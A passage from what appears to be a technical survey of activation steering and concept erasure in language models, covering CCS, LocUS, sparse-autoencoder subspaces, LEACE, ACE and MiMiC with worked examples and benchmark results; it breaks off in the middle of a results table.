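Let W be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. After projection onto these directions, the activations of class c have mean squared length tr(WᵀS_cW), where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries. CCS looks for the W that makes this large for the target class t and small for the average of the others:

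maximise tr(WᵀA_tW), where A_t = S_t − r × (mean of S_c over the other classes)

The solution is the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. For k = 1, wᵀA_tw is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest one. Each further dimension adds the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue.

The last step projects the target's displacement onto the subspace, v = WWᵀδ_t, and scales the result to length 1. CCS adds this single vector to the activations at one layer, after multiplying it by a fixed fraction of each activation's length. The change therefore always has the same direction, though its size varies from token to token. CCS uses the k dimensions only to filter the displacement before steering.

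To illustrate the filter, suppose the first axis carries the concept, the second carries a topic, and δ_t = (3, 4), so the raw displacement points more towards the topic than the concept. Suppose also that the target class has variance 1 along both axes, while the other classes have an average scatter of 1 along the concept axis and 25 along the topic axis. With k = 1, the steering direction depends on r as follows.

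| r | A_t | Steering direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rows (10, 12) and (12, 17) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 1 | rows (9, 12) and (12, −8) | (0.89, 0.46) |
| 3 | rows (7, 12) and (12, −58) | (0.98, 0.18) |

At r = 0 nothing changes, and at r = 3 most of the topic is gone. With k = 2 the projector would be the identity, so it would filter nothing for any r. The filter also depends on the other classes varying along the unwanted direction. If only the target's texts were long, length would look like part of the target concept and CCS would keep it.

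### What the tests of CCS found

The first test deliberately introduced a confound. For ten AxBench concepts, the researchers sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with natural proportions of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Without projection, the displacement from the grand mean scored 0.565 on AxBench with the natural set and 0.306 with the skewed one, where its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849. With projection, CCS scored 0.543 with the skewed set, and the cosine was 0.071. Deleting the topic direction, which requires topic labels, gave 0.583. CCS still scored 12% lower with the skewed set than with the natural one, but it recovered most of the score lost to the confound without using topic labels.

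The main comparison covered three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and four benchmarks. The benchmarks were AxBench, TruthfulQA and two that measured how strongly replies expressed the Big Five personality traits and basic emotions. CCS beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The results for Gemma are typical.

| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
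|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA of the target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| SEA | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

On AxBench, a plain instruction to include the concept in the reply still scored higher than CCS in every model: 0.97 against 0.78 in Llama, 1.05 against about 0.86 in Qwen, and 1.03 against 0.84 in Gemma. CCS led on the other three benchmarks, but the prompt was a one-line template, and Gemma did worse with it on TruthfulQA than with no edit. A more carefully written prompt might close some of those gaps.

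CCS also had more settings to tune than most of the other methods, since the researchers chose k and r separately for each concept. Tuning does not explain the whole lead, because with k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, CCS still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations and scored 0.70 on AxBench in Gemma. The chosen values of k are hard to interpret as the dimension of a concept, because they vary between models. For agreeableness, the selected k was 2 in Llama, 1 in Qwen and 32 in Gemma. The selected r for agreeableness in Gemma was 0, which switches off the subtraction of other classes.

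CCS differs from the difference of means in two ways: it uses the grand mean as its reference point, and it projects the vector. The researchers tested these changes separately on AxBench. Projection alone raised the score of the difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36. When the vector started from the grand mean, projection added only 0.17 to 0.19. The smaller gain suggests that the two changes remove some of the same contamination. A contrast with a single neutral class picks up that class's peculiarities, and averaging over many classes dilutes them.

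CCS obtained most of the benefit with a background of only 5 to 10 other concepts. Its score peaked at 0.814 with 20 concepts and fell at 50, possibly because a larger background includes concepts related to the target, and the method then suppresses the directions they share with it.

To check the model judge, 23 people rated 296 replies from CCS, three other steering methods and the unedited model, without knowing which was which. They ranked the five in the same order as the judge, and both gave CCS an average of 1.01. CCS won between 58% and 67% of the direct comparisons with each alternative. Human and model ratings agreed less on individual replies, with a correlation of 0.55 for the concept but only 0.19 for fluency, partly because people gave 77% of the replies full marks for fluency. Most replies also had only one human rater. The study is good evidence for the ranking but weaker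 evidence for the size of any one difference.

A final test used 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B, with five concepts and 30 conversations per method. It counted replies that expressed the concept and were at least passably fluent.

| Method | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT (an affine edit of each coordinate) | 52% | 37% |
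| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

The two leading methods declined for different reasons. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept. With CCS, 98% of replies kept the concept, but the share that were passably fluent fell from 98% to 83%. The judge did not rate relevance to the user's question after the first turn, so a reply could ignore the question and count as a success if it kept up the concept. This favours methods that push the concept hard.

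### A subspace from the output vocabulary

*Locus* (Tallini, Basile et al., 2026) introduced LocUS, which takes its directions from the model's weights. The unembedding matrix converts the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It has one column per token, and moving the activation along a token's column raises that token's score. The columns for words such as "stupid", "hate" and "idiot" therefore span a subspace with a known connection to insulting text.

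LocUS first uses these columns to decide where to intervene. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and LocUS scores each head by how well a small set of the chosen columns can reconstruct its output. It keeps heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average, at most about 5% of them. Within each of these heads, it then selects 20 columns, translates them into the head's own coordinates, and projects a difference of means onto their span, so the subspace filters a fixed vector, as in CCS.

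Tallini and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy in three models. LocUS reduced them more than the plain difference of means did in eight of the nine cases. In Mistral-7B, for example, the share of positive continuations of film reviews fell from 63% to 25.4% with the difference of means and to 0.9% with LocUS. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed the same, but LocUS made the model less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.8 to 11.6 with LocUS, compared with 6.9 for the difference of means.

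Most of the gain came from choosing the heads. Head selection without the subspace reduced positive continuations in Mistral to 1.2%. Projection mainly helped protect MMLU accuracy, and projection without head selection did not improve the trade-off.

The method applies only to properties that particular words carry. It can also inherit a confound through the word list, which was derived automatically from the contrast data in the experiments. For sentiment in film reviews, the head with the highest score in one model matched the words "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which relate to the topic rather than the sentiment. But a person can read and correct a word list before steering, unlike a direction from SVD.

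### Whether a new sample would give the same subspace

A subspace estimated from a few hundred pairs in thousands of dimensions may depend heavily on which pairs were sampled. The usual check is the bootstrap, which draws n pairs at random with replacement from the original n, recomputes the subspace, and repeats this many times. If P and Q are the orthogonal projectors onto the k-dimensional subspaces from two such draws, their overlap is tr(PQ) / k. This equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles, so it is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

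For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) shares one direction with the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The principal angles are 0° and 90°, and the overlap is 0.5. Two random subspaces overlap by k/d on average, which is below 0.01 for k = 32 and d = 4,096, so even a modest overlap is well above chance in a large model. Saha and colleagues use the median overlap between bootstrap draws to decide which layers to edit. They prefer consecutive layers where the subspace is stable and accounts for much of the difference between languages.

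The check should compare whole subspaces, because individual directions can be unstable even when the subspace they span is stable. Suppose the first three singular values are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. A slightly different sample may swap the first two directions or rotate them within their plane, but the plane will hardly move. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) gives a general stability theorem that compares the sampling error with the gap between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped. In this example the gap is 0.1 at k = 1 and 3.9 at k = 2, so k = 2 is the safe cutoff.

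Single vectors need the same check. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences from random subsets of a set of 500 pairs, with 25 trials per subset size, and compared them with the vector from the full set. Similarity generally rose with the number of pairs, but the rate varied notably between datasets, so no one sample size suits every concept. Because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, similarity is pushed towards 1 as the subsets grow, which makes the estimates look somewhat more stable than they are.

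A subspace can be highly stable across bootstrap draws without representing the intended concept. If 90% of the texts with the concept are about one topic, nearly every draw will have the same imbalance, so the topic direction will keep appearing. Detecting this problem requires comparing the subspace with one computed from a second set of pairs, written about other topics or in another format.

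## Building a subspace from sparse autoencoder features

PCA and SVD compute their directions from the contrasting texts, so quirks of those texts can become part of the subspace. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions beforehand, from a model's activations on large amounts of ordinary text, so the contrasting texts serve only to select among them.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty

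An SAE has m features, with m usually much larger than d. Its encoder computes a value zⱼ for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from these values:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼᵀh + bⱼ)

ĥ = z₁f₁ + … + zₘfₘ + c

The encoder direction eⱼ determines when feature j is active, and the decoder direction fⱼ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The offsets bⱼ and c are also learned. In the form given in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), training minimises

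‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most values at zero. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together rebuild h with values 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds h by itself with a value of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third.

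### From the dictionary to a subspace

The usual route has four steps.

1. Run the model and the SAE on texts with and without the concept, and score each feature by how differently it behaves on the two sets. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the difference in how often a feature is active and keeps the top 300.
2. Select K features and make their decoder directions the columns of a matrix Φ.
3. Factorise Φ = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same subspace. The orthogonal projector is P = QQᵀ.
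4. Use P to ablate the subspace, replace its content or filter a steering vector.

The third step is necessary because decoder directions overlap. If Φ has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the vector (1, 0, 0) already lies in the plane they span, so a projection onto that plane should leave it unchanged. QQᵀ does this, but ΦΦᵀ sends the vector to (1.36, 0.48, 0).

*EmoRSS* (2026), which aims to stop models from refusing harmless but emotional requests, uses P to filter a direction w. It projects w onto the span of the 32 decoder directions most aligned with it and scales the result to length 1. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) builds two subspaces, one from the features most relevant to a topic the model should forget and one from the least relevant.

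An engineer can also change feature values directly, without the projector. Setting feature j to a value s and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged gives h' = h + (s − zⱼ)fⱼ. When the feature is active, zⱼ is a linear function of h plus a constant, so this is a rank-one affine edit that measures h along eⱼ and changes it along fⱼ. When the feature is inactive, the edit adds the fixed vector sfⱼ.

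### Weekdays on a circle

"Feature" can also mean a property that the model itself represents, and representing it may take more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be two independent one-dimensional features. But if a model places the days of the week around a circle, they form an irreducible feature, because each coordinate constrains the other.

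To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the results with PCA. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the whole group was active.

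They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly. For each prompt, they moved the day's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a model can have a representation without being able to use it for the task.

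The plane found through the SAE was slightly less effective than one fitted directly to the activations at the layer where it was fitted, but it transferred better to another layer. The measure was the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so lower is better. At layer 8, the SAE plane reached −2.01 and the directly fitted plane reached −2.58. When the same planes were applied at layer 6, the SAE plane reached −2.32 and the directly fitted plane reached 0.03.

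When a model represents the days of the week on a circle, no fixed steering vector can move every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps from each day to the next sum to zero, so a difference of means over those pairs would be the zero vector. A rotation in the plane of the circle moves every day forward by one, and it is a linear edit of rank two.

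Clear examples are rare, however. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 and could not tell whether few multi-dimensional features exist or whether they had failed to recognise more of them.

### Why a standard SAE splits such a feature

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that standard SAEs split multi-dimensional features into many near-duplicate directions.

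The first is geometric. If an SAE may use only one direction at a time for a circle, it has to approximate each point by the nearest of its lines through the centre. Keeping the error below 5% of the radius takes 32 evenly spaced lines, and keeping it below 2.5% takes 63. In general, for a feature of q dimensions and radius t, with at most a < q directions active at once, the number of directions needed for an error of ε is at least

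C(t/ε)^((q − a)/a)

where C does not depend on ε. If a is at least q, then q perpendicular directions are enough and the error is zero.

The second reason applies even then. In the earlier example, two directions could rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but adding a third in the same plane lowered the penalty from 7λ to 5λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for points spread evenly over a sphere and a small enough λ, adding any new direction within the subspace to a perpendicular basis lowers the average loss. The proof covers only the penalty on the sum of values, so it does not show that SAEs with a fixed number of active features must split features. A synthetic test suggests that a tight limit on active features also causes splitting. Halving the limit from 64 to 32 raised the number of directions sharing a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to 647.

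### A dictionary of subspaces

Their alternative, SASA, replaces each decoder direction with a group of r directions. It computes a vector of r numbers, pᵢ = Eᵢh, for each group i, then keeps the s groups with the longest vectors and adds up their contributions Dᵢpᵢ. SASA does not penalize individual numbers within a group, so splitting a feature gives no advantage. A separate penalty on the singular values of DᵢEᵢ shrinks unneeded dimensions in each group.

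Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three standard designs on GPT-2. All four had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active numbers per token. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token. The table shows the best result among the three standard designs on each test.

| Test | Standard SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions preserved after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
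| First letter of a word: main features silent, another takes over | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Share of a concept family carried by other features | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting activity from a written explanation | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The third test somewhat favours SASA, because it scores a group of six directions against single SAE features. The second and fourth tests are stronger evidence, because the second scores individual numbers for every design and the fourth gives each design six directions. SASA did worse on reconstruction. It also did worse on explanation, possibly because one description fits a group with several related values less well.

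For steering, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group in Mistral-7B that best separated month names from other words. Removing its subspace lowered the probability of a month as the next token from 86.1% to 40.9%, so the model could still produce months without it. In prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from the group raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors never raised it above 8.3%. Results for weekdays were similar. The measure counts any month as a success, which a single vector can achieve, so it does not test whether the group's several dimensions help an engineer choose June over July.

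### Choosing features when a concept is split

Feature splitting also makes it harder to choose features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), Liu, Wang and Zou tested four common rules for scoring features. As they increased the number of selected features from 100 to 1,500, steering improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. Some sets made up of the top 50 features and 50 drawn at random from the next 100 also steered better than the top 100.

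Their explanation is that an SAE can split a concept into features that have similar effects but very different scores. Their method, NIFS, selects main features in ranked order and adds each one's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity from a larger candidate pool. It weights each neighbour by its similarity to the closest main feature. It then sums the weighted directions into one fixed vector, so the operator has rank zero.

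NIFS raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, four scoring rules and three tasks, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Seventeen of the gains were statistically significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). On a larger model, Gemma3-12B, NIFS raised the success rate in 11 of 12 combinations.

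The advantage of SAE methods over a plain difference of means depended on the model. On the toxicity task in Llama-2-7B, the difference of means reached 67.9%, well below every SAE method. On a knowledge-conflict task in Gemma2-2B, it reached 60.3%, slightly above every SAE method, with or without NIFS.

### Sixteen SAE features against sixteen singular vectors

An SAE can also be trained directly on the differences between contrasting activations. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation from texts containing the concept with its nearest neighbour from the other texts, then trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences within pairs. They did not centre the differences and left out the decoder's bias, so the SAE reconstructs each difference as a sum of non-negative multiples of its decoder directions. They used two contrasts,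 medical versus general answers and unsafe versus safe replies.

They then replaced the SAE with the top 16 singular vectors, trying each with both signs, and kept the rest of the procedure. In each case, a language model used steered replies to name the concept behind each direction, and a panel of model judges filtered out vague, irrelevant or duplicate directions.

To score a direction, they used it to steer replies to 128 instructions, used a model to name the main concept added to each reply, and averaged the similarity between the names. A high score means the direction adds a similar concept regardless of the instruction. The numbers of surviving directions are in parentheses.

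| Contrast | Model, layer | Difference of means | SAE | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) |
| Medical | Llama3.1-8B, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) |
| Medical | Llama3.1-8B, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.384 (7) |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.446 (4) |
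| Unsafe | Llama3.1-8B, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe | Llama3.1-8B, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | 0.385 (1) |

SVD scored higher in five of the eight cases, so the SAE has no general advantage in consistency. Filtering accounts for part of the gain over the difference of means, since randomly chosen differences also improved when Hiramatsu and colleagues filtered them the same way.

The SAE and SVD directions differed more in the concepts they represented than in their scores. For the unsafe contrast, the SAE directions mostly represented kinds of harm, such as hacking, explosives, grooming and disinformation, while many SVD directions represented safety precautions, legal compliance or empathy. In the later Llama layer, the only surviving SVD direction made replies include the word "online". Trying both signs may explain some of this difference, since the reverse of an unsafe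 direction can be a safe one. When Hiramatsu and colleagues allowed more than 16 directions, the SAE produced more concepts, and finer ones, while SVD gained few.

### Are SAE directions more interpretable?

The case for SAEs depends largely on their feature labels. These usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so a label can accurately describe what a feature detects without showing how amplifying it changes the model's output. Labels can also fail to explain why a feature was selected. For example, of the five features that one scoring rule ranked highest for reducing toxicity in Gemma2-2B, three had labels about art and design, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoided the first problem by labelling directions according to their effect on replies, but they had no human labels to check the model judges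 against.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on how well they detect tokens in the input and how well they make the model produce them. They used the unembedding matrix to list the tokens that each feature's decoder direction favours. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. Its output score measures how likely the model is to produce a token from the list after they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt.

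Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. One feature in an early layer detected the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature with a high output score in a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. In Gemma-2, high input scores were concentrated in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third.

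AxBench found that SAE features were much weaker for steering than the best supervised methods. Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, which raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares their results with AxBench's lower published scores. Because AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, discarding a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filtered averages cover an easier set of concepts than the averages for the competing methods.

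Features in later layers can be harder to control. In a 9-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* found that 2.7% of selected features at layer 20 needed a steering strength above the largest tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

Finally, an SAE subspace can miss part of the concept. *SAIF* (2025) writes an activation as the SAE's output plus an error. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies this to the difference of means, which becomes

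μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Σ (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻)fⱼ + (ε̄⁺ − ε̄⁻)

where bars denote averages over the texts with and without the concept. Any part of the concept that exists only in the errors is invisible to feature selection, and a small average error over ordinary text does not guarantee that this part is small. Keeping only K features can lose more. An engineer can check the total loss by projecting the difference of means onto the chosen subspace. If the difference is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the projection keeps 9/25 of the squared length, or 36%.

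## Affine maps with closed-form solutions

An engineer who has found the directions that represent a concept still has to choose A and b. A common approach is to set a condition on the edited activations, such as equal means for texts with and without the concept, and find the affine map that meets it with the smallest expected squared change, E‖h' − h‖². For several useful conditions, the solution is a formula in means and covariances, so gradient descent isn't needed.

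### LEACE: the smallest edit that equalises the means

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest affine edit that stops linear classifiers from detecting a concept.

Let z be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let c be the vector of covariances between z and each coordinate of the activation. If p is the share of texts with the concept, then

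c = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

so c points along the difference of means, and it is zero exactly when the two means are equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that c = 0 is also exactly the condition under which no linear predictor of z beats a constant guess, for any convex loss. One half of the proof is short. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if every activation sat at the mean of its class. If the classes have the same mean, the predictor has nothing to tell them apart by.

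We can derive the map in three steps. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of all the activations together, and assume that Σ is invertible.

1. Moving the overall mean would only add to the change, so the best edit has the form h' = h − M(h − μ) for some matrix M.
2. The covariance between h' and z is c − Mc, so the condition is Mc = c.
3. The expected squared change is the sum of mᵢᵀΣmᵢ over the rows mᵢ of M, and row i must satisfy mᵢᵀc = cᵢ. Minimising each row separately makes it a multiple of Σ⁻¹c.

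The result is

h' = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The edit changes the activation along c but measures it along Σ⁻¹c, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. The operator has rank one.

Suppose Σ = diag(4, 1), c = (0.2, 0.2) and μ = 0. Then Σ⁻¹c = (0.05, 0.2), and the edit subtracts 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ from both coordinates:

A = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]]

Orthogonal ablation along c instead subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from both coordinates. This also equalises the means, but it changes the activations more on average. The table shows the effect of both edits on a displacement of one standard deviation along each axis.

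| Activation | After LEACE | Squared change | After orthogonal ablation | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.6, −0.4) | 0.32 | (1, −1) | 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.2) | 1.28 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Sum = expected squared change | | 1.6 | | 2.5 |

LEACE moves the second activation further than ablation does, but it saves more on the first, where most of the variance is.

Earlier erasure methods used an orthogonal projection because it moves each activation to the nearest point in a given subspace. But making the means equal only requires the map to send c to zero. This doesn't determine which subspace the edited activations end up in, so the projection can be oblique. LEACE is an oblique projection except in special cases, such as when activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction.

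The general formula covers concepts with more than two classes. It whitens the activations, finds their component in the subspace that correlates with the labels, converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. Erasing a concept with k classes removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues also proved that the same map minimises the expected change under every norm that comes from an inner product, so the engineer does not have to choose one.

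### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to convex losses, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

Suppose 90% of texts with the concept score 1 on some linear measure and the other 10% score −9, while 90% of texts without it score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both groups have a mean of 0. Yet a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it 81% of the time, and a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of texts correctly. Logistic regression would miss this pattern because the rare extreme scores cancel the common ones.

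Nonlinear classifiers can recover even more, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking general nonlinear classifiers will damage the activations unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the means and covariances.

LEACE may also remove information that the engineer wants to keep. If gender correlates with profession in a dataset, erasing gender removes some information about profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that makes the concept linearly undetectable while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

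Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Its gender gap, the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158, so linear erasure had not removed everything that correlates with gender.

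They then erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger models. Because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, they fitted the maps in order, each on activations that the earlier maps had already edited. Other fitted maps used at several layers should be fitted in order for the same reason.

| Bits per byte of text (lower is better) | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
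|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| Orthogonal erasure (SAL) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Word frequencies alone, no context | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random control shows that these models depend specifically on part-of-speech information. The gap between LEACE and SAL shows how much of the damage from the orthogonal method was avoidable. But in Pythia 6.9B, applying LEACE at every layer left the model worse than a predictor that ignores context, even though each edit was the smallest possible at its layer.

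### ACE: choosing where the component ends up

LEACE removes a distinction between two groups of texts, but the goal of steering is usually a particular outcome. Affine concept editing (ACE), used in the earlier refusal example, sets an activation's component along the difference of means to a chosen level.

Let r = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and let u be r scaled to length 1. The new coordinate along u runs from uᵀμ⁻ at α = 0 to uᵀμ⁺ at α = 1, so it equals uᵀμ⁻ + α‖r‖. Adding it to what ablation leaves gives

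h' = (I − uuᵀ)h + uuᵀμ⁻ + αr

The second term, the reference point, keeps the result from depending on where the origin lies. Suppose casual texts average 12 along a formality direction and formal texts average 17. On a scale where casual is 0 and formal is 1, plain ablation puts every activation at −2.4. If a constant vector shifted every activation so that the averages became 22 and 27, ablation would put them at −4.4, although the relation between casual and formal texts would be the same. ACE at α = 0 puts them at the casual average in both cases.

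An orthogonal projector is the right choice for ACE, which uses one, because ACE's condition applies to each activation separately and the shortest way to change one coordinate is to move along its axis. LEACE's condition applies only to averages. In the worked example, LEACE left (2, 0) and (0, 1) with components of 0.85 and −0.42 along the difference of means, while orthogonal ablation left both with 0.

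Across ten open models, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* found that ACE controlled refusal more consistently than addition did. In preliminary tests, more sophisticated erasure methods such as LEACE did not improve results and often made them worse. This may be partly because LEACE leaves variation along the difference of means.

### When the class is known, a translation is enough

LEACE applies one map to all texts, so the activation alone determines how far the map moves it. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) addresses an easier case, in which the engineer knows which activations belong to the source class (toxic text, for example) and edits only those.

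Let the source class have mean μₛ and covariance Σₛ, and let the target class have mean μₜ. If the edited source activations must have mean μₜ, the expected squared change for a source activation is

‖μₜ − μₛ‖² + tr((A − I)Σₛ(A − I)ᵀ)

The condition fixes the first term. The second term is never negative and is zero when A = I, so the best affine map is h' = h + μₜ − μₛ, which adds the difference of means at strength 1. If the source activations do not vary in some directions, other maps do equally well.

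This gives the ordinary steering vector a theoretical justification, but like Im and Li's theorem it concerns distances between activations rather than the quality of the text. It also assumes that the class is known. In the LEACE example with classes of equal size, the means differ by (0.8, 0.8). Shifting one class by this difference moves half of the texts a squared distance of 1.28, an average of 0.64 over all texts, compared with 1.6 for LEACE. Both edits equalise the means, but LEACE's is larger because it doesn't use the class.

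In practice the engineer has to estimate the class. Singh and colleagues predicted gender with a small neural network that was 96.8% accurate. For toxicity, they edited an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Such an edit is affine within each predicted class but not overall.

### MiMiC: matching the covariance as well

Because a translation leaves the spread of the source class unchanged, Singh and colleagues added a second condition, that the edited source activations must also have the target's covariance Σₜ. They call the solution MiMiC, for minimally modified counterfactuals:

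h' = μₜ + A(h − μₛ), where A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

In one dimension, A is the target standard deviation divided by the source standard deviation. If the source has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 7 and standard deviation 3, then h' = 7 + 3(h − 2). An activation of 3, one standard deviation above the source mean, maps to 10, one standard deviation above the target mean. A factor of −3 would also match the variance, but it would send activations above the source mean to below the target mean and move activations further on average. In higher dimensions, infinitely many matrices match the covariance, and MiMiC's formula gives the one that avoids needless reflections and rotations.

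For covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 9), the formula gives A = diag(0.5, 3). Both diagonal entries differ from 1, so A − I has rank 2, the full dimension. In general, MiMiC's A − I has rank d because two estimated covariance matrices will differ in every direction. MiMiC is therefore affine but not low-rank, and the engineer has to estimate far more numbers than for a mean.

MiMiC also has an interpretation in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. Here, the optimal map minimises the average squared distance that the source activations move to match the target distribution. If both distributions are Gaussian, MiMiC is optimal among all maps, affine or not, because a mean and a covariance describe a Gaussian completely. For other distributions, it still matches the means and covariances but may not match their other features. For example,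 it can stretch two separate clusters but cannot merge them into one.

Even when two classes have equal means, activations from the same class can cluster together. The second condition, equal covariances, removes this kind of bias. The expected squared distance between two independent activations is the squared distance between their means plus the traces of their covariances. Once both classes have the same mean and covariance, the expected squared distance is the same within a class as between classes.

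Singh and colleagues tested the maps on the same biographies that Belrose and colleagues used. They edited each text's activation and then trained a classifier to predict profession. The table gives the gender gap, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.143 (78.6%) |
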